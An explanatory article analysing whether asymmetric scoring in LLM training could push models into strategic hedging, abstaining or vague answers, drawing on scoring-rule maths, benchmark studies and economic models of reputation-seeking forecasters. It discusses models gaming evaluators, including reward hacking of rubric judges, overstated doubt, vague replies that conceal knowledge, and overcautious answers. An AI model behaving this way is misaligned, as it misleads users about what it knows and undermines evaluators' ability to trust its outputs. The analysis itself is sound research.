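# Could asymmetric evaluator penalties train language models into strategic non-committal answers?

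## How language models are scored in training, and what a non-committal answer is

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining, and then adjust it in later stages by scoring its answers. The evaluator that assigns the scores may be a person, a second model that predicts people's ratings, or a program that checks answers against a key. These later stages make high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent, so how an evaluator treats errors can affect how readily a model commits to a claim.

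If a confident wrong answer loses more points than a confident right answer gains, a model may learn to hedge, stay vague or decline to answer, even where it would have been right. Economists have described similar behaviour in human forecasters who want to look well informed. The opposite fault, confidently stating something false, is better known and is called hallucination. Both faults depend on the scores given for a wrong answer and for no answer.

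### Five replies to one question

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. A model might give any of these replies:

| Reply | Kind of answer | Names a city? | Admits doubt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra." | Confident and right | Yes | No |
| "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not certain." | Hedged | Yes | Yes |
| "I don't know." | Abstention | No | Yes |
| "It's a city in the south-east of the country." | Vague | No | No |
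| "Sydney." | Confident and wrong | Yes | No |

The term "non-committal answer" covers hedged answers, abstentions, vague answers and evasions. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. In a hedged answer, the model makes a claim but marks it as uncertain, and the claim can be wrong ("I think it's Sydney"). In an abstention, the model openly declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge, not for safety reasons as in a refusal. A vague answer is true, but it would be just as true if the capital were Sydney or Melbourne, so the user cannot tell whether the model knows the capital. In an evasion, the model talks about something else, such as how the Australian parliament works.

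Developers do not regard all of these as faults. OpenAI (2025), in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, ranked the outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains how the company reorganised the document a year later. Two of the 2025 examples concern MD5 hashes, 32-character codes that a standard formula computes from any text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web and a model may well have memorised it, so OpenAI counted "If I remember correctly", followed by the right code, as a minor flaw. A model is unlikely to have memorised the hash of "gremlin", so OpenAI wanted it to reply "I'm not sure" and point to a tool that computes hashes. OpenAI judged these similar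 expressions of doubt differently because the model was likely to have memorised only the first answer.

The ranking leaves out vague answers. It also orders the outcomes without showing how far apart they are, so it can't show whether a penalty is asymmetric. A common scoring rule gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for no answer and −L for a wrong one, where L is the error penalty. The penalty is asymmetric when L is greater than 1, because a confident error then falls further below no answer than a confident success rises above it.

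Researchers who count non-committal answers have to make sharper distinctions than ordinary language does. For *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), a study of why models answer when they should abstain, two annotators sorted the opening words of replies into "epistemic deferral" or "substantive answer". The main word list left out openings that could lead to either. This two-way sort has no separate category for hedged or vague replies. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that errors are hard to define in replies made up of several vague claims, and they avoid the difficulty by assuming that every text is either valid or an error. Vague answers are therefore the least well measured type of non-committal answer, although they may be the most useful to a model that benefits from never being caught in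 an error.

### From scores to behaviour

The standard way of training on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict those rankings. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the assistant to raise the reward model's scores for its answers to some 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

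The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. Only differences between these numbers have a meaning, which the following formula fixes:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Some invented figures show how an error penalty can arise from this. If raters prefer "Canberra" to "I don't know" in 73% of comparisons, the formula puts the two answers about 1 point apart. If they prefer "I don't know" to "Sydney" in 95% of comparisons, the gap is about 2.9 points. On the scale where a right answer earns 1 and no answer earns 0, the error penalty L is then about 2.9, though no rater chose that figure. Raters who did not know that Sydney was wrong would have produced different gaps, since a reward model learns what people preferred and has no independent access to the truth. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the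 method, stresses that the preferences are also noisy and may vary from one rater to another. In the InstructGPT project, the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

In the last step, which repeats many thousands of times, the assistant writes an answer and the reward model scores it. The algorithm then changes the assistant's internal settings slightly to make answers that scored better than expected more likely and those that scored worse less likely. Because the same settings produce the answers to all questions, a manner that scores well on some prompts, such as opening with a qualification, can spread to prompts that no rater has seen. Ouyang and colleagues limited these changes by adding a penalty for drifting too far from the model that imitated the contractors, to stop the assistant from over-exploiting the reward model.

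InstructGPT was an early example of a model that hedged unnecessarily. Asked a simple question, it would sometimes say that there was no single answer and list several, even when the context made one answer fairly clear. Its developers suspected that this came from their instructions to contractors to reward "epistemic humility". The contractors may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference from them. The developers reported no experiment to confirm this. Rewarding hedges directly is also different from heavily penalising confident errors, though both could produce the same behaviour.

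Some training uses automatic grading instead of raters. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero on problems with known solutions. The model was rewarded when its final answer matched the solution, and also for keeping to a required format. Under this kind of grading, hedging around a correct answer doesn't lower the reward. "I don't know" fails to match the solution just as a wrong answer does, so there is no extra penalty for an error and guessing can only help. Kalai and colleagues found that the great majority of popular benchmarks grade in the same right-or-wrong way, and they argue that this pushes developers towards models that guess confidently. Asymmetric penalties are therefore not a feature of every evaluator, and one widely used kind encourages guessing instead.

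Developers increasingly use rubrics to score tasks that have no answer key. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how a rubric breaks quality into explicit criteria, a language model judges the response on each one, and a formula combines the judgements into a single number. Whether such a grader penalises a confident error heavily depends on what the criteria say and how the judge applies them. Developers also mix methods. After the stages focused on reasoning, Guo and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 through another round of reinforcement learning to fit it to human preferences. A released model may therefore have learned from several evaluators that treat errors differently, which makes it hard to trace its caution to any one of them.

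### Calibration and proper scoring rules

We can only judge whether a model is too cautious if we have a standard for how cautious it should be. Calibration is part of that standard. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

Calibrated forecasts can still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Such forecasts resemble vague answers, and this problem is one reason to score forecasts individually.

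A proper scoring rule is a score for stated probabilities whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports what she believes. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", in 1950. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better.

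Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right about Canberra and must state its confidence. If it states 70%, its penalty is 0.09 when it is right and 0.49 when it is wrong, which averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it states 50% or 90%, the average penalty rises to 0.25. Understating and overstating confidence by the same amount raise the average penalty equally, so the model gains nothing by understating its confidence. The forecaster who always announces 30% also does worse under the Brier score than a colleague who can separate days with a 10% chance of rain from days with a 90% chance and reports those chances. Her average penalty is 0.21, while her colleague's is 0.09.

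Accuracy does not have this property, because it depends only on the answer and not on the stated probability, as *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) notes. Even proper rules can produce different models in practice. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained language models to forecast real events with five different proper rules as the reward. In theory all five favour the same honest report, but the resulting models differed in calibration and in how they used the range of probabilities. Experiments are therefore needed to find out what a model learns to say under a given score, since this may differ from the report that the score favours.

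### The hypothesis as a chain of conditions

The claim that asymmetric penalties produce strategic non-committal answers needs four things to hold together:

1. Evaluators punish confident errors more than they reward confident successes.
2. Non-committal answers escape the punishment.
3. Training is strong enough to exploit the difference.
4. The caution that results exceeds the model's real doubt.

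Each condition can fail while the others hold. Raters may overlook confident errors, or like confidence so much that they forgive them. An evaluator may penalize confident errors but also mark "I don't know" as a failure, so a model can't avoid a penalty by abstaining. A hurried human reader might accept a vague answer that a program checking for the word "Canberra" would mark wrong.

Training can change a model's behaviour a great deal. One course of reinforcement learning raised the share of problems DeepSeek-R1-Zero solved in a difficult American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training can also teach a model to exploit weaknesses in an evaluator. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while strong judges without it preferred the original. Neither result concerns hedging, though,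 and a slightly better score for a cautious tone might be too weak an incentive to change behaviour.

A model that abstains more when errors are penalized more heavily may be behaving as it should. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1+L). A doctor's assistant, for example, should need more confidence before answering than a pub-quiz partner. Frequent abstention therefore doesn't prove that the incentive is distorted. The hypothesis requires that the model overstate its doubt or give vague answers that conceal information it has.

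"Strategic" here means that the evaluator's rewards shaped the answer, rather than the model's knowledge, whether or not the model planned it. InstructGPT's hedging is suspected to have arisen because contractors followed an instruction, a reward model reproduced their preferences, and an algorithm raised the probability of whatever scored well. None of these steps required the assistant to want approval or have any notion of a rater. A model that did reason about its grader might develop the same habit, and the hypothesis covers both cases.

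### Telling strategic caution from honest doubt

The basic test compares how confident a model sounds with how often it is right. For example, a researcher might collect a thousand answers that begin "I'm not sure, but I think". The phrase is a fair description if about 60% of the answers are right, but it overstates the model's doubt if 95% are. When the model abstains, the researcher can insist on a best guess and count how many are correct.

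Doubt expressed in words has to be converted to numbers before it can be scored. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) does this with a lexicon of hedging expressions, each paired with a distribution over the confidence it conveys. A distribution works better than a single number because readers differ about how sure "probably" sounds. The readers here were a group of language models, so the lexicon may not match how people interpret the same phrases.

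*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) applied a simpler form of the comparison. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so most of the hedging was deserved, and it carried some information about real doubt. But the wording of the answers only weakly predicted whether they were right, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of right from wrong answers. Three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. When a question left out something essential, such as whom or what it was about, the models pointed out the gap or stated an assumption in only 27 of 471 attempts. This looks far more like too little caution than too much.

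A mismatch may also appear because the model is a poor judge of its own knowledge and underrates itself without being rewarded for it. To distinguish this from a learned response to scoring, a researcher can train copies of one model under different error penalties and ask each for both a free answer and a best guess. If the guesses stay equally accurate while one copy more often says it doesn't know, the penalty has changed the model's answers but not its knowledge. Some of that change may be a proper response to higher stakes, so only the part that the penalty and the accuracy of the guesses together cannot justify counts as strategic.

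Vague answers are hard to score in any of these ways, because they contain no claim specific enough to mark. A model that would have said Canberra and one that would have said Sydney can both answer "a city in the south-east". To tell them apart, the researcher has to ask which city, and a model that names the right one every time already had the answer when it gave the vague one.

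## What a fixed penalty for wrong answers makes it best to say

Under the rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for no answer and −L for a wrong one, a model with probability p of being right has an expected score for answering of

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Abstaining always scores 0, so answering is the better choice when this expression is above 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, or

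p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. The table gives t for four penalties and applies each threshold to a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score for answering when 60% sure | Better choice when 60% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

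With a penalty of 9, one wrong answer cancels nine right ones, so a model has to be right nine times in ten to average a score of zero.

Kalai and colleagues, who used these four penalties in their tests, point out that an evaluator can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving partial credit for abstaining. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns these into 1, 0 and −L, where L = t/(1 − t). Neither step changes which choice has the highest expected score. An exam that gives 75% credit for a blank therefore creates the same incentive as one that gives no credit for a blank and deducts 3 points for an error. A rater who gives five stars to a right answer, four to "I don't know" and one to a wrong answer is also applying an error penalty of 3, perhaps without realising it.

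A flat penalty affects whether the model should name a city, but not which city. A model that gives Canberra a probability of 80% and Sydney 15% does better naming Canberra than Sydney whatever L is, because every wrong city loses the same number of points. This stops being true if the evaluator penalizes common mistakes less. Suppose the model puts Canberra at 50% and Sydney at 45%, and the evaluator deducts half a point for a common error such as Sydney but 1 point for any other. Naming Canberra then has an expected score of 0 and naming Sydney about 0.18, so the model does better by giving the answer it thinks is less likely.

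### Benchmarks where a guess costs nothing

Most of the tests that developers use to compare models set L at 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading abstaining is never the best reply, however little the model knows. Each reply scores either 1 or 0, and "I don't know" always scores 0. Some reply must be right, so the model must estimate that at least one reply has a probability above zero of being right. That reply has an expected score above 0, so it beats abstaining. Even a 1-in-365 guess at a stranger's birthday has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

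"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten evaluations featured on four popular leaderboards to see how common such grading is. SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software problems, gives a faulty repair the same score as an admission that the model could not find one. Humanity's Last Exam, with 2,500 academic questions, likewise uses accuracy as its main measure. Only one of the ten, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting doubt, and it may still favour guessing. Its language-model graders mark replies to real users out of ten, and their instructions assign 3 or 4 to an unhelpful reply and 5 or 6 to a fair one with problems such as factual errors. An "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer, which would make the penalty for errors negative.

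More capable models will still have this problem, because some questions will always be beyond them. The same paper shows, for an idealised set of arbitrary facts, that a model's error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appeared only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays. Later training can teach it to abstain on these questions, but developers get no credit for abstentions on accuracy-based tests.

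Two of OpenAI's smaller models show the effect. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. They first gave the models no instruction about scoring, then told them to make a best guess because only right answers would earn credit.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
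| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini is 4.6 points more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes 56 more errors per hundred questions. An error penalty of 0.09 would give GPT-5-mini the higher score. At a penalty of 1, both models score below zero, so a model that abstained on every question would beat both.

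The instruction to guess also serves as the best-guess test of honest doubt described earlier. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions per hundred but got only about 6 more right. Its extra guesses were right roughly 9% of the time, so any error penalty above about 0.1 would justify abstaining. GPT-5-mini therefore seems to have abstained mainly when it did not know the answer. But this average could hide a smaller group of questions that it could have answered, and SimpleQA consists of obscure facts, so it is a poor test for excessive caution.

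A second experiment shows how judging models by accuracy can discourage developers from fixing the problem. The researchers had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice, and replaced the answer with "I don't know" if the model judged its two attempts inconsistent. For GPT-5, this check reduced the error rate from about 44% to 14%, but accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. With an error penalty of 1, the check raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models showed the same pattern, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check in every case.

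Right-or-wrong grading, which has no extra penalty for wrong answers, can explain why models bluff but not why they would hedge too much. It also affects training only indirectly. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, designs and training methods by their effect on benchmark scores, but they did not train a model under each kind of grading and compare the results. GPT-5-mini abstained on most of SimpleQA even though abstaining does not raise accuracy, so benchmark scores cannot be the only influence. If some evaluators make models too cautious, they are more likely to be human raters, reward models or rubrics than these benchmarks.

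### Adding a hedged answer

The threshold formula covers only two choices, answering or not answering, but a model can also give a hedged answer such as "I think it's Canberra". Kalai and colleagues leave such replies to future work. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes them in the ranking described earlier, above no answer if they are right and below it if they are wrong. Under the Spec's defaults, a model should say "I don't know" when it has no leading guess, and "I think" or "I believe" when it has one that may well be wrong. It should mention doubt whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does, and be more explicit when an error could cause serious harm.

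OpenAI has since revised the document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 removed "outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models" and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The version of 29 October 2026 makes honesty and transparency one of five central values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. The calculations here use the order from October 2025 because a general commitment to honesty does not rank the five outcomes.

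The best reply depends on how much the outcomes differ in score, which the ranking doesn't specify. The table assigns three sets of invented scores to the five outcomes and shows the range of p in which each kind of reply has the highest expected score.

| | Costly errors | Half stakes | Free hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged, right | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
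| Hedged, wrong | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Confident, wrong | −4 | −1 | −4 |
| Abstaining is best | below 0.59 | below 0.5 | never |
| Hedging is best | 0.59 to 0.91 | never | up to 0.93 |
| A confident answer is best | above 0.91 | above 0.5 | above 0.93 |

Under "costly errors", a confident answer has an expected score of p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, and a hedged answer has 0.7p − (1 − p), or 1.7p − 1. The hedge beats abstaining when p is above about 0.59, and the confident answer beats the hedge when p is above about 0.91. Without the option to hedge, the model would switch from abstaining to a confident answer at 0.8. With it, the model would hedge both when it is 70% sure, where it would otherwise abstain, and when it is 85% sure, where it would otherwise answer confidently.

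The "half stakes" scores also follow OpenAI's ranking, but they give the model no reason to hedge. A confident answer has an expected score of 2p − 1, and a hedged answer has half that. When p is above 0.5, the confident answer scores highest. When p is below 0.5, both answers have negative expected scores, so silence is best because it scores 0. At exactly 0.5, all three replies tie.

If a right hedge earns h and a wrong one loses w, hedging is the best reply over some range of p only when w/h is less than L. This means the hedge has to reduce the loss from an error by a larger factor than it reduces the gain from a success. Under "costly errors" the hedge meets this condition, cutting the loss to a quarter and the gain only to 70%, but under "half stakes" it halves both and so fails. An evaluator who gives little credit for a right hedge and penalizes a wrong one only slightly less than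 a wrong plain answer will therefore push a model towards plain answers and plain abstentions, even if the evaluator ranks the hedge in the middle.

Under either of these scoring schemes, someone who knows how the model works can still infer a definite range for its confidence from the kind of reply it gives. Under "costly errors", "I don't know" means that the model's confidence is below 0.59, "I think" means that it is between 0.59 and 0.91, and a plain answer means that it is above 0.91. A large penalty moves the boundaries between these ranges but doesn't make them overlap. An asymmetric penalty by itself therefore makes answers more cautious and less precise than a stated probability, but not misleading. This assumes that the model can estimate p well, since one that underestimates p will abstain too often under any penalty above zero.

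### When hedges escape grading

The "free hedges" column differs from "costly errors" only in that a wrong hedged answer carries no penalty. A hedged answer is then worth 0.7p, so it beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. The confident answer is worth more than the hedged one only when 4.3p is greater than 4, which means p above about 0.93. The model should therefore say "I think" both before a guess with a 5% chance of being right and before a claim it is 90% sure of.

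If the model's confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across its questions, then under "costly errors" it abstains on 59% of them, hedges on 32% and answers confidently on 9%. Its hedged answers are right 75% of the time. Under "free hedges" it hedges on 93% of the questions, and those answers are right 47% of the time. A user who has learned that "I think" means about a 75% chance of being right would now trust the model's wild guesses too much and its near-certainties too little, because free hedging leads the model to express the same doubt about both.

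An evaluator could arrive at such scores unintentionally. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sets a hard competition math problem. OpenAI gives the label "minor issues" both to a reply that tries two approaches and admits failure and to a wrong solution that flags a doubtful assumption. A grader who used only those labels would penalize a hedged error no more than an abstention, as in the "free hedges" column. Other examples are stricter. When a user asks for the hash of "gremlin", OpenAI counts a made-up code as a violation even after "I believe it's", and marks the same code without the hedge as worse. So the penalty for a hedged wrong answer may vary from task to task under one set of guidelines.

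Every wrong hedge, even one with a clear warning, should arguably carry some penalty. Kalai and colleagues observe that some people ignore low-confidence warnings and may be better served if the model withholds its answer. They also show that measuring calibration would not catch the problem, because a model that always answers wrongly with 0% stated confidence has no calibration error. But a developer who penalized wrong hedges as much as confident errors would remove any reason to hedge, and users would lose guesses they might have found useful.

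Vague answers can do more damage than free hedges, because they contain nothing to mark as wrong. Suppose an evaluator using the "costly errors" scores gives half a point to "a city in the south-east of the country". The model gets this half-point whether or not it could name the capital. Naming the city with a hedge is worthwhile only if the model assigns it a probability above about 88%, and naming it confidently only above about 91%. Below 88% the vague reply is best, so a model that assigns Canberra a probability of 85% gives the same answer as a model that could only guess. The vague reply would be worth no more than an abstention if the evaluator gave it no credit.

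A less precise answer is sometimes better. Under OpenAI's guidance, a model asked how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age should say "over 100" or "100-150" rather than give an exact figure such as 127. Such an answer fits the evidence, and a grader can check it because it could still be wrong. OpenAI also rejects empty expressions of doubt. If a user asks why one company wants to buy another, it is a violation to reply that the reason is "hard to say" and all speculation, but acceptable to pass on the reports and note the lack of official confirmation. A grader applying this standard has to know what the model could have said, which is harder than checking an answer against a key.

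### When the threshold is not the user's own

Even if every hedge and vague answer is graded fairly, a fixed penalty can be wrong for the person asking. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing an acronym's expansion does less harm than inventing a lift's weight limit. They note that a rule which gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one sets a 50% confidence threshold for answering, which will not suit every use. The "net score" in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 uses this rule.

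Suppose a wrong answer does a quiz player as much harm as a right answer does good, but does an engineer nine times as much harm. Their thresholds for answering are then 0.5 and 0.9. A model trained with the engineer's penalty will tell the quiz player "I don't know" even when it is 85% sure of the answer. That response is correct under the model's scoring rule, but a listener who takes it literally will think the model knows far less than it does. The training therefore rewards the model for overstating its doubt, even though each answer is graded correctly.

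The opposite mismatch can do much more harm. Suppose again that the model's confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and count a right answer as worth 1 point to each user. The quiz player gains an average of 0.25 points per question with a threshold of 0.5, and 0.09 with the engineer's threshold of 0.9. The engineer gains an average of 0.05 points per question with a threshold of 0.9, but loses 0.75 with the quiz player's. A developer who cannot tell which of the two is asking therefore has a reason to prefer the more cautious setting, which may be why a model seems too cautious to most of its users.

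A model could serve both users if it had information about the stakes of each question, which is the idea behind tests that state the penalty in the prompt. But ordinary users seldom say how sure they want the model to be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. The model then has to infer the stakes from the question or use whatever confidence threshold its training rewarded.

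## Economic models of forecasters who are judged on reputation

Few human forecasters are judged by a scoring rule fixed in advance. An economist's clients read her forecasts, see what happens and decide how good she is, and their opinion affects her fees and her next job. The penalty for an error is its effect on her reputation, which can depend on what everyone else expected and how candid her clients think she is. Economists study this situation as reputational cheap talk, in which an adviser's message has no direct effect on her payoff and she chooses it to look well informed.

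Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) presents an early and influential model in which two managers make recommendations one after the other. Each has a private signal, meaning evidence that only she can see. The signals of able managers tend to agree with one another, while those of weak managers are noise. The second manager therefore has a reason to herd, which means repeating the first one's recommendation even when her own signal contradicts it. If both prove wrong, an observer can attribute the error to bad luck that misled able managers too, but a manager who is wrong alone has no such excuse.

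Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) found in *Reputational cheap talk* that a forecaster may suppress her evidence if it contradicts what the public already expects. This does not require correlated signals, or even another forecaster.

### A worked example

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. Good forecasters receive evidence that points to the right answer 90% of the time, and weak ones 60%. The two types are equally common, and nobody knows which type a forecaster is, not even the forecaster herself. The public gives A a probability of 80%. One forecaster's evidence points to B, and she must name one answer to an evaluator who takes reports at face value and later learns the right answer.

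She first works out which answer is more likely. Evidence is right 75% of the time on average, so the chance that A is true and her evidence is misleading is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, and the chance that B is true and her evidence is right is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. A is therefore still more likely, with a probability of 0.20/0.35, or 57%.

She then considers how the evaluator will judge her. A right answer raises the probability that she is a good forecaster from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. Her expected reputation is 0.57 × 0.6 + 0.43 × 0.2 = 0.43 if she says A and 0.37 if she says B, so she says A and the public never learns about her evidence.

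| Public belief in A | Does the evaluator learn the truth? | Her own belief in A | Expected reputation if she says A | Expected reputation if she says B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Yes | 57% | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 60% | Yes | 33% | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 60% | No | 33% | 0.53 | 0.47 |

When the public belief in A is 60%, her evidence for B is strong enough to make B the more likely answer, and reporting it honestly is best for her reputation. But if the evaluator never learns the truth, saying A is better for her reputation even at 60%. Good forecasters' evidence points to A in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of cases and weak forecasters' evidence in 52%, so saying A makes her look slightly better.

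The first and last rows describe different faults. In the first, A is her best guess, so a client who wants only a best guess loses nothing. But her answer doesn't reveal that she is only 57% sure, rather than the 92% she would have been if her evidence had pointed to A. In the last row, she names an answer that she thinks has only a one-in-three chance of being right.

For this two-answer case, Ottaviani and Sørensen derive the exact range of public beliefs in which a forecaster reports her evidence honestly. With the numbers used here, it runs from 25% to 75%. The upper limit equals the average forecaster's accuracy, because a signal that contradicts the public's belief outweighs it only if the signal is more likely to be right than the belief is. This result requires that only two signals be possible. When evidence can vary continuously in strength, they prove that full honesty fails for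 almost any public belief.

The same arithmetic explains how a whole profession can agree on the basis of very little evidence. If the public again starts with a 60% belief in A and the first forecaster's evidence points to A, she says so, and the public's belief rises to 82%. That is above the 75% limit, so the next forecaster says A whatever her evidence, and so does everyone after her. A hundred forecasters may then agree although only the first has revealed any of her evidence to the public. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Professional advice*, prove that when signals vary in strength, the public similarly stops learning after a finite number of experts, while still unsure of the truth.

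### An asymmetric penalty that nobody chose

In the worked example, a right answer raises the forecaster's reputation by 0.1 and a wrong one lowers it by 0.3. If the gain from a right answer is scaled to 1, the error penalty L is 3, even though the evaluator has only applied the laws of probability. The asymmetry arises because forecasters are usually right, so the evaluator learns little from a correct answer and more from an error.

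This holds generally if the forecaster cares about the probability that she is good and a right answer always counts the same. Her reputation cannot be expected to rise or fall on average, so if the average forecaster is right with probability a, the gain multiplied by a must equal the loss multiplied by 1 − a. Hence

L = a/(1 − a)

and the confidence threshold t = L/(1 + L) is simply a. When the average forecaster is right 90% of the time, the error penalty is 9, and at 95% it is 19. A profession that becomes more accurate therefore faces a more lopsided penalty.

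The penalty does not cause the herding in the example, because A and B carry the same gain and the same loss. It affects the forecaster's choice once she can decline to answer. If declining leaves her reputation at 0.5, she should answer only when she is more than 75% sure. With evidence for B, she would decline in every case where the evaluator learns the truth, because either answer would give her an expected reputation below 0.5.

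A more thoughtful evaluator would draw an inference from silence. Forecasters whose evidence points to A are 82% or 92% sure and speak up, so a silent forecaster must have evidence for B. Once the truth is known, the evaluator can judge her exactly as if she had said B. Declining to answer therefore protects her only if the evaluator does not consider why she declined.

Admitting ignorance can even hurt an expert's reputation more than guessing. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2020) models experts who may face unanswerable questions, and finds that even good ones are reluctant to admit ignorance when their reputation is at stake. In a variant of the example, suppose good experts know the answer to 90% of questions and weak ones to 60%, and each can tell when she does not know. If an expert says "I don't know", an evaluator who expects experts to admit ignorance lowers her reputation from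 0.5 to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. A right answer raises it to 0.6. Even if a wrong answer cut it to zero, guessing would give her a higher reputation on average than admitting ignorance, as long as her guess had more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

Checking predictions afterwards does not remove the temptation to bluff, because some guesses turn out to be right. Backus and Little propose checking how hard the question was. If the evaluator learns that no expert could have answered it, an expert who said "I don't know" keeps a reputation of 0.5, while one who answered confidently is revealed to have bluffed.

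### Forecasts that are numbers

Professional forecasters more often predict a quantity, such as next year's economic growth, and can shade it by any amount. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, assume that the public expects a value μ and that each forecaster also has a noisy private signal, s. An honest forecast is a weighted average of the two:

h(s) = w × s + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ/(τ + ν)

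Here τ is the precision (1 divided by the variance) of her signal, and ν is the precision of the public expectation. If the public expects growth of 2%, her signal indicates 4%, and both are equally precise, then w is one half and her honest forecast is 3%.

Suppose the evaluator expects honesty. If the forecaster announces 3%, he infers that her signal was 4%. Once the growth figure comes out, he will rate her by how close her signal came to it. She expects growth of 3%, so she wants him to believe her signal was 3%. An honest forecaster with that signal would announce 2.5%, so she announces 2.5% too. In general, she gives her signal a weight of w² instead of w, which moves her forecast closer to what the public already believed.

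A shrewder evaluator could not undo the shading by working back from 2.5% to 4%. If he did, she would again want him to think that her signal had been 3%, and would change her forecast accordingly. For the same reason, no arrangement in which her words reveal her exact signal can last. In an equilibrium, where the evaluator correctly anticipates her behaviour and she has no reason to change it, she can pass on only part of what she knows.

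One such equilibrium has two messages, "above 2%" and "below 2%". If the public's uncertainty about growth and the noise in the forecaster's signal both have a standard deviation of one percentage point, a listener should interpret these as forecasts of 2.56% and 1.44%. These forecasts are right on average, so nobody can accuse her of biasing them. But she sends the same message whether her signal is 2.1% or 6%. There is also always an equilibrium in which her message carries no information and the evaluator ignores it.

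In *Professional advice*, which uses a different kind of signal, Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no equilibrium has more than two messages with distinct meanings. An expert can convey the direction of her evidence but not its intensity, and if the public is already sure enough, she cannot convey the direction either. A forecast such as "growth will be higher than people expect" resembles a vague answer because it is less precise than what she knows. But unlike "a city in the south-east of the country", it takes a side and can prove wrong.

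Contests have the opposite effect. Suppose only the forecaster who comes closest wins a prize, as in newspaper rankings that write up the most accurate economist. Most of her rivals will cluster near 2%, so a win there would be shared with many others, while a correct forecast far from 2% would have few rivals. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that, with a very large number of contestants, each gives her private signal a weight of

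C = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ)/(2ν)

which is always greater than the honest w. With equal precisions C is about 0.62, and a forecaster with a signal of 4% announces 3.24%.

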